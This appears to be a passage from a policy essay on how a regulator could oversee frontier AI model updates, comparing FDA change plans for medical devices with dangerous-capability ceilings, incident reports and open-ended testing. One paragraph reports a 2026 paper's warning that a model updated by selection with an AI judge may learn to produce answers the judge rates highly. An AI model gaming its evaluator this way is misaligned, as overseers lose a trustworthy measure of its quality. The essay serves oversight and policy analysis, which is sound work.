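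A plan for a frontier model would also need maximum scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer would have to stop and report if an update exceeded one. Fibresolve's pass marks are minimums, because the danger is that an update makes the device worse at its job. An update to a frontier model can be dangerous because it makes the model better at something, such as devising biological weapons or hacking into computers. DeepSeek's reasoning training, which made a model far better at mathematics, would easily have passed a test that only checked whether the model had got worse.

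A regulator also could not wait for the developer to advertise a new ability. The manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor needed a new submission because it wanted to claim that the device could predict instability. Without that claim, hospitals would probably have kept using the monitor as before. Users of a general-purpose model will discover its unadvertised abilities themselves, so the duty to report has to depend on what the model can do.

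Even then, tests with a maximum permitted score cover only the dangers that someone thought to list. The regulator would also need incident reports after release and open-ended testing, in which experts look for unexpected abilities. Neither provides the clear pass-or-fail result that lets the FDA approve a change in advance.

Developers also increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that if a company uses an AI judge to choose an update to a medical model, the updated model may have learned to give answers the judge rates highly, and that judges from different model families can share the same errors. The paper proposes that companies document a separate clinical evaluation of any such update, even if an approved plan covers it. It notes that the evidence is still early, with 19 of its 66 references being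 preprints, but the precaution is sensible for frontier models too.

A plan would be most useful for updates to a model that the regulator had already examined. A model trained from scratch is closer to a new device, so the regulator would have to assess it and agree on a new plan with the developer. At the recent pace of releases, the regulator could have to do this every few months for each company.
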